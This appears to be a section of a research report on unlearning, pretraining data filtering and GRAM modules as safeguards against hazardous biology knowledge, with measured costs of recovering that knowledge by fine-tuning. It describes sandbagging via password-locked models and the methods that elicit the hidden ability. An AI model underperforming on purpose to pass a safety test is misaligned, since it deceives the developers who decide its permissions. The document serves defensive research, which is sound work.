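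### Whether the recovered answers are real knowledge

Most of these language-model results rest on multiple-choice scores, which can rise without the model regaining usable knowledge. A small experiment examined this in six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning the RMU version on school mathematics problems raised its WMDP biology score from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%, so on that score alone the knowledge seemed to have returned.

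Some other versions also scored higher, but for reasons that had little to do with biology. The version unlearned with gradient difference gained 28 points on WMDP and 30 on MMLU, which suggests that unlearning had broken the model generally and that any training would have repaired it. Another version rose from 26.8% to 49.3%, although it wrote incoherent text no matter what it was asked.

The experimenter also restored scores by cancelling the shift that unlearning had caused in the activations, then read the models' explanations for answers that had changed. Only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers came with reasoning that supported them. The rest had contradictory reasoning or text that didn't match the chosen option. But only 60% to 63% of the answers that the unlearned models had gotten right all along came with supporting reasoning, so much of the incoherence came from unlearning itself.

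The samples were small, so these percentages are rough. They still weaken the claim that fine-tuning returns a model to its original state. A customer who wants a working laboratory protocol needs much more than a model that can pick the right answer to a four-option question. But the percentages don't support the claim that unlearning removed the knowledge, since a large share of the recovered answers had sound reasoning behind them.

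### Passwords and deliberate underperformance

Suppression can also happen without unlearning. A model might deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A company that relied on the test would then conclude that the model lacked some dangerous skill and give it broader permissions.

To test whether suppressed abilities can be recovered, researchers build models with an ability they know is there. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. For tasks that required long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU questions answered without written reasoning required a few hundred demonstrations. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one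 set of problems also recovered performance on others.

Elicitation failed when the demonstrations were often wrong or the model couldn't imitate them well, and adding more demonstrations didn't help. Researchers who could recognise good answers could still recover most of the performance by rewarding them, as long as the poor demonstrations were good enough to start from. Elicitation is therefore least reliable when a model's hidden skill exceeds its testers' own, because they can't supply good demonstrations.

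Other experiments measured how little it takes to bring out an ability that a model has but doesn't normally use. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters produced up to half the performance gain of ordinary fine-tuning. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits of information in one example can be enough, and that the amount of information a model takes in during training differs depending on whether the training elicits an existing ability or teaches a new one.

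Elicitation works only if the model already has the ability. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 worked examples of reasoning greatly improved a model with 32 billion parameters, but did little for the 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions, or made them worse. A model that improves greatly after a handful of examples therefore very probably had the ability already, but if it doesn't improve, the ability may be absent or the examples may be the wrong ones.

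Some elicitation methods fail to recover certain hidden abilities. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers hid abilities with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activations unless the password is present. Prompting recovered multiple-choice performance, but only fine-tuning restored the ability to write code. Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations, failed even on the multiple-choice questions.

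The table shows accuracy, in per cent, from a later comparison in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). The study hid the ability in two ways in each of two versions of the model Mistral, a base version and one trained to follow instructions.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
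|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| The paper's own change to the weights | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly here on the password-locked models, given that it had worked well in 2024. Its results on the base version varied by 12 to 17 points between runs, so better-tuned training might have worked better. Random noise had almost no effect, although in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) it had improved the scores of models that were only instructed to underperform. A tester who used only one of these methods could have declared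 an ability absent when another method would have found it.

Success on password-locked models may also be weaker evidence for an elicitation method than it seems. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that these models are too easy to unlock to test elicitation methods fairly, and describes sandbagging models that better resist both prompting and further training.

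### Unlearning in layers

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) propose in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* that ordinary unlearning creates a single inhibitor that hides all the forgotten material, and that retraining on any part of that material switches the inhibitor off. This would explain why training on some forgotten facts can bring back the others.

The proposed remedy is to create several inhibitors. The method divides the forget set into parts A, B and C. The model first unlearns A while continuing to train on B and C, then unlearns A and B while training on C, and finally unlearns all three. If an attacker retrains the model on C, that should disable only the last inhibitor and leave A suppressed by the earlier ones.

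The table shows percentage accuracy on WMDP after retraining. Random guessing would score about 25%. The attacker retrained the model on multiple-choice questions or on the raw text the questions were based on.

| Retrained on | Tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, raw text | Layered RMU, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43 | 26 | 50 | 36 |
| C | B | 39 | 34 | 44 | 42 |
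| B | A | 41 | 31 | 48 | 44 |
| A | B | 41 | 40 | 45 | 49 |
| A | C | 45 | 50 | 49 | 54 |
| B | C | 46 | 50 | 48 | 54 |

Layering protected A almost completely from someone who had only questions from C. It did not protect C from someone who had questions from A, as the hypothesis predicts, because retraining on A disables every inhibitor. A supplier could therefore use A for the material that attackers are least likely to have. But raw text weakened the protection considerably, and someone with virology papers would have raw text.

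The method also needs careful tuning at every stage. The model has to distinguish each part from every other, which means 3 pairs for three parts and 45 for ten. Qian and colleagues accepted a loss of up to 10% of the model's accuracy on the retain set.

### Moving the weights further from the original

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues noticed that the methods easiest to reverse had barely changed the classifier's weights. Their own two methods force a larger change. One adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the model by training it on the retained pictures. The other adds a term to the training objective that rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, including when the attacker had 100 of the forgotten pictures.

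The methods that resisted relearning best had the lowest accuracy on new pictures, which the researchers describe as a basic tension. The results also come from small image classifiers. For language models, *Distance Is Not Enough* argues that distance from the original weights doesn't predict resistance well by itself. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how training updates the weights instead of how far they move. One version stayed close to a model trained only on retained data throughout a relearning test, but the attacker in that test had only a tenth of the forget set.

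An older defence shows how a safeguard can look strong because it has damaged the model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which trains a model against simulated attackers, and reported that its safeguards survived thousands of fine-tuning steps. On the image classifiers, TAR was no more resistant than the unlearning method it started from. In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) fine-tuned a TAR-protected Llama model on hazardous material for 500 steps and tested it every 100. Its average error rate on WMDP biology, where more errors suggest a safer model, was 92%. Guessing gives an error rate of only about 75%, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers. Its average accuracy on general questions was 14%.

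### Distillation into a fresh network

The strongest defence is to train a new network on the unlearned model's outputs (distillation) and discard the old weights. Lee and colleagues did this using a network with random starting weights. The new network learned from outputs that no longer included the unwanted ability, and it did not inherit what remained of that ability in the old weights. Under attack, it regained the ability much more slowly than the unlearned model did, in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

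Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + α β N

where θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise and β sets its size. Here α controls the damage and has nothing to do with the α in gradient difference. At α = 0, the weights don't change. At α = 1 and β = 1, nothing of the old network remains. Higher values of α made the ability harder to recover but lengthened the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost.

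That is still most of the compute needed to train a model. The method makes more sense for developers who already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, since they would only have to add the unlearning step. The result also depends on how well the unlearning worked. On arithmetic, RMU left a model with 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it should have kept, and 6.8% on the multiplication and division it should have lost. With MaxEnt, the figures were 80% and 1.3%. Distilling the RMU model gave less protection than distilling the MaxEnt model.

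The evidence is weaker for realistic hazards. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, a small commercial model, to remove the knowledge tested by the WMDP benchmark. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other defences offered a similar balance between safety and general ability. The researchers suspect they trained too little, because they distilled on only 0.015% as much data as the model's original training used. They expect a developer with the full data and more computing power to do better, but they measured a clear advantage only in small models built for the experiment and trained to forget Korean or multiplication.

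## Fine-tuning tests on models that were never taught an ability

Lee and colleagues judged their strongest unlearning method by how closely the resulting model matched one trained on perfectly filtered data. If the filter removed virology, a model trained on that data should have no hidden knowledge of the subject for an attacker to uncover. The attacker would have to teach the model virology or find a way to use the model without teaching it.

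### How a filter picks out documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from the full data and the others from filtered versions. The filters targeted the subject matter of WMDP's biology questions, a harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge. The filter works in stages:

1. A large language model reads 24,453 documents on the target subject and lists their key terms, such as "pathogen". According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post, a summary by the research group that co-ran the project, the resulting blocklist has about 6,000 terms.
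2. A simple program searches all of the more than 400 million documents for those terms. A document with fewer than two of them goes straight into the training data. About 91.6% of the pre-training documents pass at this stage.
3. A classifier reads the rest. This is a small language model fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, and it estimates how likely each document is to contain the target material.
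4. The program discards documents that score above a threshold and returns the others to the training data.

For example, a leaflet on hospital hygiene might contain several blocked terms, but the classifier should let it through. Because the word search takes so little computation and the classifier processes less than a tenth of the collection, the classifier added only 0.83% to the computation used for training.

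Tokens here are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads, not the access tokens of earlier sections. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion tokens richer in specialised material. Their strong filter discarded every document flagged by the word search, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. Their weak filter used the classifier in the second phase and discarded only 4.96% of the documents there, because the classifier labelled nearly half of the flagged documents harmless.

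The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

They also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the usual WMDP biology test, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version.

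Filtering doesn't always work so completely. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an Anthropic experiment that filtered out material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, while the model kept its useful abilities. If that means a third of the margin over guessing, a model that scored 55% on four-option questions would drop to 45%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

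### Teaching the filtered models what they had missed

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the target subject. They went through the 24,453 documents twice, for a total of about 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights). They compared filtering with circuit-breaking, set up here to disrupt the model whenever it processes forbidden material. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the circuit-broken ones.

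The difference was even clearer with unrelated text. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit-breaking, much as harmless data often undid unlearning in the last section, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, because training on articles without virology can weaken a block but can't teach a model virology.

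The attack stopped at 10,000 steps, which O'Brien and colleagues concede isn't a large amount of training. Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the code and hardware to run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues describe the models as resisting the attack for up to 10,000 steps, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiment as showing that up to 10,000 steps are enough to recover the lost performance. It estimates that one such run costs about $50. Under either reading, the experiment gives no reason to expect that the model would still lack the ability if the attacker kept training it.

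Filtering had mixed results against other attacks. The filtered models revealed more than the circuit-broken ones when the prompt included 16 sample questions with answers, but they held up better on average against prompts that a program had optimised to break the safeguard. Directly altering the activations worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not when the model had to rate each answer separately, so the attack may have taught the models how to guess. Combining filtering with circuit-breaking gave the best protection across the attacks.

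O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, on the theory that false beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge would be to fill. This had no convincing benefit, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit patterns in the test.

Filtering seems better suited to removing knowledge than propensities, so a fixed profile built by filtering can leave out virology but probably not harmful propensities. Other researchers have found that models trained on less toxic text are sometimes easier to provoke into toxic replies, perhaps because they never learned to recognise such text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, so a developer can keep it out, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with anything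 without any particular document.

### Filtering words instead of documents, and the effect of scale

A document-level filter has to keep or discard a whole article. An article about genetically modified crops may have one sentence on producing a hepatitis vaccine in sweet potatoes. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens, so that the model could learn from the rest of the article. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, because their models, at 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any dangerous ability.

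Rathi and Radford compared two methods, loss masking and removal. Loss masking leaves the medical words in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those words in the input with a placeholder. To find the words, Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier that uses the text on both sides of each word, since a word like "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security.

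In a direct comparison on models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens did as much damage to medical ability as filtering documents and less damage to biology. The advantage grew with scale. Rathi and Radford measured it as

slowdown = C / C*

where C is the computing power used to train the filtered model and C* is what an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. In other words, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

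The largest token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Their written answers to health questions were also much worse. One model, for example, wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Rathi and Radford report a tenfold drop in correct answers in one part of their paper and a drop of up to twentyfold in another.

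When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model, the differences were much smaller than the 7,000-fold slowdown, so that figure doesn't show how much more effort an attacker needs. The table compares the amount of text this fine-tuning took with the amount needed after RMU, the unlearning method from the last section.

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning text needed to restore medical ability, relative to RMU |
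|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering by loss masking | 3 times |
| Token filtering by removal | 13 times |

Document filtering did far worse in Rathi and Radford's tests than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it outperformed the other methods by more than a factor of ten. The two studies used different comparison methods, subjects and measures. Rathi and Radford also chose the learning rate that restored each model fastest, which makes the attack stronger. The advantage in *Deep Ignorance* may therefore not carry over to other settings.

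Filtering training data depends on accurate labels. In one study, even a small rise in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by discarding anything even slightly suspicious and training a larger model on what remains, though this also somewhat reduces the model's general ability.

A model that has never seen medical text can still be trained to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the token-removal model refused held-out medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. Rathi and Radford think it learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

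Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of scale may eventually reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses or from a handful of examples in its prompt.

### Genome models trained without viruses

Developers of biology models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, have filtered the training data for public releases. Evo 2's developers trained their DNA model without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open's developers trained their protein model without viral sequences and those on an official list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but barely changed its performance on other proteins. This result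 applies to the model as released, before any attempt to restore what is missing.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, ran such a test on the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. They fine-tuned it on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans and kept another 12 for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy on viruses that infect only bacteria.

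The tests measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each position. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random has a perplexity of 4. The table also includes a later replication by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*.

| Version of Evo 2 | Median perplexity on the viruses used for fine-tuning | Median perplexity on held-out viruses |
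|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues: original | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Black and colleagues: fine-tuned on bacterial viruses | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Black and colleagues: fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |
| Righetti and colleagues: original | 3.61 | 3.60 |
| Righetti and colleagues: fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.44 | 3.09 |

The model got much better at the viruses it had trained on, but its improvement on new ones was small and not statistically significant in either experiment. The first experiment had only 12 held-out genomes, so a real improvement would have been easy to miss. Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape the immune system. No version of the model had trained on that virus. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the version fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, while a specialised public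 tool scored 0.8.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how far knowledge gained through fine-tuning generalizes. They held out one species and fine-tuned Evo 2 on close relatives in the same genus. Within 50 steps, or less than an hour on one high-end chip, the model predicted the held-out species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. It did much worse when they held out a whole genus. In one family of viruses, 1,000 steps reduced perplexity on the held-out genus by about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps had no significant effect. Apparently, an attacker needs data on close relatives of a species, but not on the species itself.

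Wei and colleagues also found signs that some of the knowledge was in Evo 2 before fine-tuning. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's activations, to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Without any fine-tuning of Evo 2, the probe's predictions had a correlation of about 0.16 with laboratory measurements. This was comparable to the correlation for an ESM-2 model trained without a filter, although Evo 2's ordinary output had shown almost no sign of this knowledge. Presumably some of what Evo 2 learned from other organisms also applies to viruses, and filtering out viral data would not remove it. The correlation is weak, however, and Wei and colleagues say the model's abilities aren't readily exploitable.

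### Protein models with and without the filter

No unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so the Evo 2 studies cannot show how much ability the filter removed or what a full recovery would look like. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues made such a comparison possible by training their own models using the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. They trained five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each with and without viral proteins.

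Filtering made models of every size worse at predicting missing parts of viral proteins and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The damage grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest model to the largest, correlation with measured mutation effects in viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but only 0.071 for the filtered ones. On non-viral proteins, both groups gained almost the same amount.

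Most of the damage involved one family, the retroviruses, where the unfiltered models also performed best. For several other families, the filter made little difference to predictions about mutations, partly because ESM-2 models are poor at viral proteins even without filtering, so there was little ability to remove.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. The table gives the computing power this took, in exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations). The figures are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals.

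| Model size | To restore prediction of viral sequences | To restore prediction of mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | Under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The most expensive recovery cost between $47 and $79 and used less than 0.5% as many tokens as the original training. The restored models got slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but far less than they improved on viruses.

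The larger models needed more fine-tuning data, both in total and as a share of their original training. Rathi and Radford found that the share falls as models grow. The two results may not conflict, because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. An attacker's total cost could rise with size in both cases, but it is only $79 for 3 billion parameters and would have to rise a lot to stop many people.

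Fine-tuning on permitted data also helped. After Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on measured mutations in non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap. An unfiltered model with the same extra training still did considerably better, so the filter remained useful against someone with no viral data.

Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so differences between sizes could partly reflect chance. Their tests measure prediction, and nobody has established how a change in these scores relates to the ability to cause harm.

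### Supplying the missing text at the time of use

An attacker may not need to change the weights, because the model may be able to read the missing information in a document, such as the virology manual on the company's shared drive in the first section's example. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version the model saw only the question, and in the open-book version it also saw the abstract with the answer. The filtered models lacked the facts but did well on the open-book version, where they could read them in the abstract.

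Circuit-breaking did interfere with the models' use of the abstracts, because it acts on forbidden material whatever its source. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit-breaking combined.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so a model that repeats its contents adds little. This is a fair reply for questions about a single abstract, but it is weaker for an agent that can search thousands of papers and combine what it finds. The experiment didn't test such an agent.

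For a hosted model, the same weakness can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without the sensitive knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. This would add a per-task grant to a fixed profile, and the provider could end the grant by disconnecting the database. The restriction would fail if other users could find the same material elsewhere and paste it into their prompts.

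### Ability that comes from outside the model

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly against relying on what a developer builds into a model. It describes three sources of ability that don't depend on a better base model.

Inference gain comes from letting a model do more computation on each request, by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. In one example, a small downloadable model with 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models by repeatedly combining its own answers. Systems gain comes from the tools and software around a model. Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown security flaw in real software. Asset gain comes from restricted resources that the developer never had, such as classified data or unpublished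 information on pathogens. In cited research, specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

Goemans and colleagues conclude that a developer's tests before release can't establish everything a model will be able to do. The developer can measure what the model does with the affordances in the test, but customers will supply others.

Asset gain threatens a filter most directly, because the documents it removes are an asset that somebody else may hold. Systems gain matters because a search tool can fetch those documents. The case for inference gain is less clear. Longer reasoning may help a model derive a missing fact from related ones, but none of the examples that Goemans and colleagues give involves a model with filtered training data. Longer reasoning also can't supply the result of an experiment that the model has never read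 about and can't deduce.

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still sets the limit on ability, since most of the impressive demonstrations used the best models available. They accept that the model remains important, but reply that cheaper models with good tools let more people reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the highest level still requires a frontier model. A filter on the newest model does not affect an older, unfiltered model that someone has improved with tools.

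### Models that keep learning after release

Pasted text disappears from a model's context when the conversation ends. A model capable of continual learning, which means updating its weights during use, would retain what it learned. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) gives the example of a model that a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory uses every day and that slowly gains abilities it lacked at release. A filtered model could learn virology this way from its users' legitimate work, without anyone intending it.

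This would also make per-task grants harder to withdraw. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) contrasts continual learning with document retrieval. An operator can delete a harmful document that a model retrieves, but if the model has absorbed the document into its weights, the operator faces the unlearning problem from the last section. A one-hour grant to read a virology paper could leave the model with a permanent ability.

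So far this is mostly a concern about future systems. Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that learns from everyday use, although the coding company Cursor was updating one specialised model several times a day. In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues still described language models as largely static. One obstacle to such learning is that neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. The Oxford group notes that the lost skills could include refusing harmful requests.

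### How much filtering raises the cost of misuse

Defenders of filtering can accept all of this and reply that filtering still increases the resources needed for misuse. The table lists the resources used in the fine-tuning experiments.

| Model | Cost of the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion parameters | About $50 of computing | Resisted the attack, or recovered by the end of it, depending on who describes it |
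| Evo 2, in Wei and colleagues' longest test of mutation effects | 28.9 chip-hours, or about $116 at $4 an hour | Came close to an unfiltered protein model at predicting mutation effects |
| Evo 2, in Righetti and colleagues' replication | About $760, including a coding agent | Improved on the viruses used for fine-tuning, with no significant gain on new ones |
| Filtered ESM-2, 3 billion parameters | $47–79 of computing | Fully restored on average |

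Computing costs alone would therefore deter almost nobody. The reply is stronger when applied to data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than this harmless substitute. Their $50 attack started with the documents already collected. Data is a much smaller obstacle for viral genomes and proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public.

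Fine-tuning also takes skill, though less than it used to. In the replication by Righetti and colleagues, Lukosiute, who had no background in biology, used the coding agent Claude Code to fine-tune Evo 2 in a weekend. The agent assembled the data, ran the training and never refused. Lukosiute had worked as an AI engineer and had access to training code that Black and colleagues lacked, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could do it. Righetti and colleagues conclude that filtering slows or deters attackers without blocking them, and they want tighter control of new pathogen datasets. The experiments on biology models give that proposal some support, because what a model learned about one group of viruses often didn't carry over to more distant ones.

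Developers who publish weights can measure the remaining risk by attacking the model themselves before release. A 2025 OpenAI study by Wallace and colleagues, cited by Wei and colleagues, proposes estimating the worst case by fine-tuning an open-weight model with ample computing power and recording the largest gain in knowledge. This test can underestimate the danger if outsiders later find better data or a better method. O'Brien, who co-led *Deep Ignorance*, worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models. He expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models become more capable.

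Filtering does more to protect a hosted model. A customer with query access can't retrain the weights unless the provider offers fine-tuning, so the missing knowledge has to come mainly through the prompt or a search tool, where the provider's filters can inspect it. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous request, so the filters would have more text to catch it in.

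## Experiments with one model whose abilities can be switched per request

With data filtering, each capability profile needs its own training run. The company in the running example might want one assistant with no sensitive knowledge, one that knows virology for the laboratory, and one that knows cybersecurity for the IT department. The supplier would then have to train three models and keep them all running, even if the laboratory asks only ten questions a day.

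Several research groups have instead tried to get many profiles from one model by making parts of it removable. Their experiments test whether switching a part off leaves the model with about as little knowledge of a subject as if it had never been trained on it. The supplier also needs a safe way to decide when to switch the part on.

### How GRAM trains removable modules

Roland and colleagues call their method GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which includes a block of artificial neurons called an MLP. GRAM adds several much smaller blocks beside each MLP, one for each sensitive subject. The small blocks for one subject form a module. The original MLPs and all the other shared weights form the core. A GRAM layer computes

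h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core block, E₂ to E_N are the modules' blocks, and each m is 1 if that block is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on, so m₁ is always 1. If E₂ belongs to the virology module and the other modules are off, the layer computes E₁(h_in) + E₂(h_in).

During training, the model predicts a batch of text, and the training program calculates a gradient, which specifies how to change each weight to reduce the prediction error. Gradient routing applies these changes only to certain weights, depending on the subject of the text. The table shows the settings in GRAM's main experiment.

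| Text | Blocks that make the prediction | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Virology paper | Core and virology module | The virology module every time, the core half the time |
| General text | Core, plus one random module a fifth of the time | Every block that made the prediction |

The supplier can answer a request without the virology module by setting the module's m to zero in every layer, which Roland and colleagues call ablation. The module's weights stay on the supplier's servers, available for the next request.

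### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues needed a score that they could compare across subjects and model sizes. They trained a baseline model on all the data and recorded how its prediction error on each subject fell during training. The compute ratio of a model M on a subject D is

CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(ℓ(M, D)) / L⁻¹(ℓ(M_BL, D))

Here ℓ is a model's final error on the subject and M_BL is the baseline. L is the baseline's learning curve, which gives its error after a given number of training steps, and L⁻¹ is the inverse, which gives the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given error. If the baseline trained for 10,000 steps, and a GRAM model with virology off predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did at step 6,000, the GRAM model's compute ratio on virology is 0.6.

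The ideal score is at least 1 for subjects the model should keep and 0 for those it should lose, but even perfect filtering leaves the score well above 0. A model trained on no virology still learns English and some biology, which help it predict a virology paper. A score of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the model kept 60% of its virology, and the fair comparison is with a filtered model's score.

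### GRAM compared with filtering

The first experiment used two million short children's stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million parameters. Four topics, including alien encounters, had their own modules. Filtering required five models, one trained only on the other 44 topics and four trained on those 44 plus one of the remaining topics. GRAM produced the same five profiles from one training run.

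The table gives the average compute ratios. The adapter method trains a base model on filtered data and then adds a small set of extra weights (a LoRA adapter) for each topic. MaxEnt is the unlearning method described earlier.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
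| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound outside. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. The filtered model also wrote about a robot.

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four specialised subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering on general text, on the subjects kept and on the subjects removed, and it used a fifth of the training compute. The supplier has to store all four modules, each a tenth of the size of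 the core's MLPs, but runs only the ones a request needs.

The researchers tested resistance to fine-tuning with 512 passages from each removed subject, or about 0.5 million tokens. They allowed up to 200 passes through the text and kept the best result. GRAM resisted about as well as the filtered models, while fine-tuning undid most of what MaxEnt had suppressed. But O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own filtered models with about 300 times as much distinct text, so this result shows only that GRAM is close to filtering against a small attack.

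In the story experiment, Roland and colleagues varied how often specialised text changed the core, from never to always. The score on kept topics rose from 0.88 to 1.04, but the score on removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89, so a developer who wants cleaner separation has to accept a somewhat weaker model. Randomly activating modules on general text during training also matters. Without it, the score on general stories was 0.98 with the modules off but only 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never been trained to leave ordinary text unaffected. With a module on for every general batch, the core came to depend on the modules and scored 0.79 without them.

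### GRAM at larger scales

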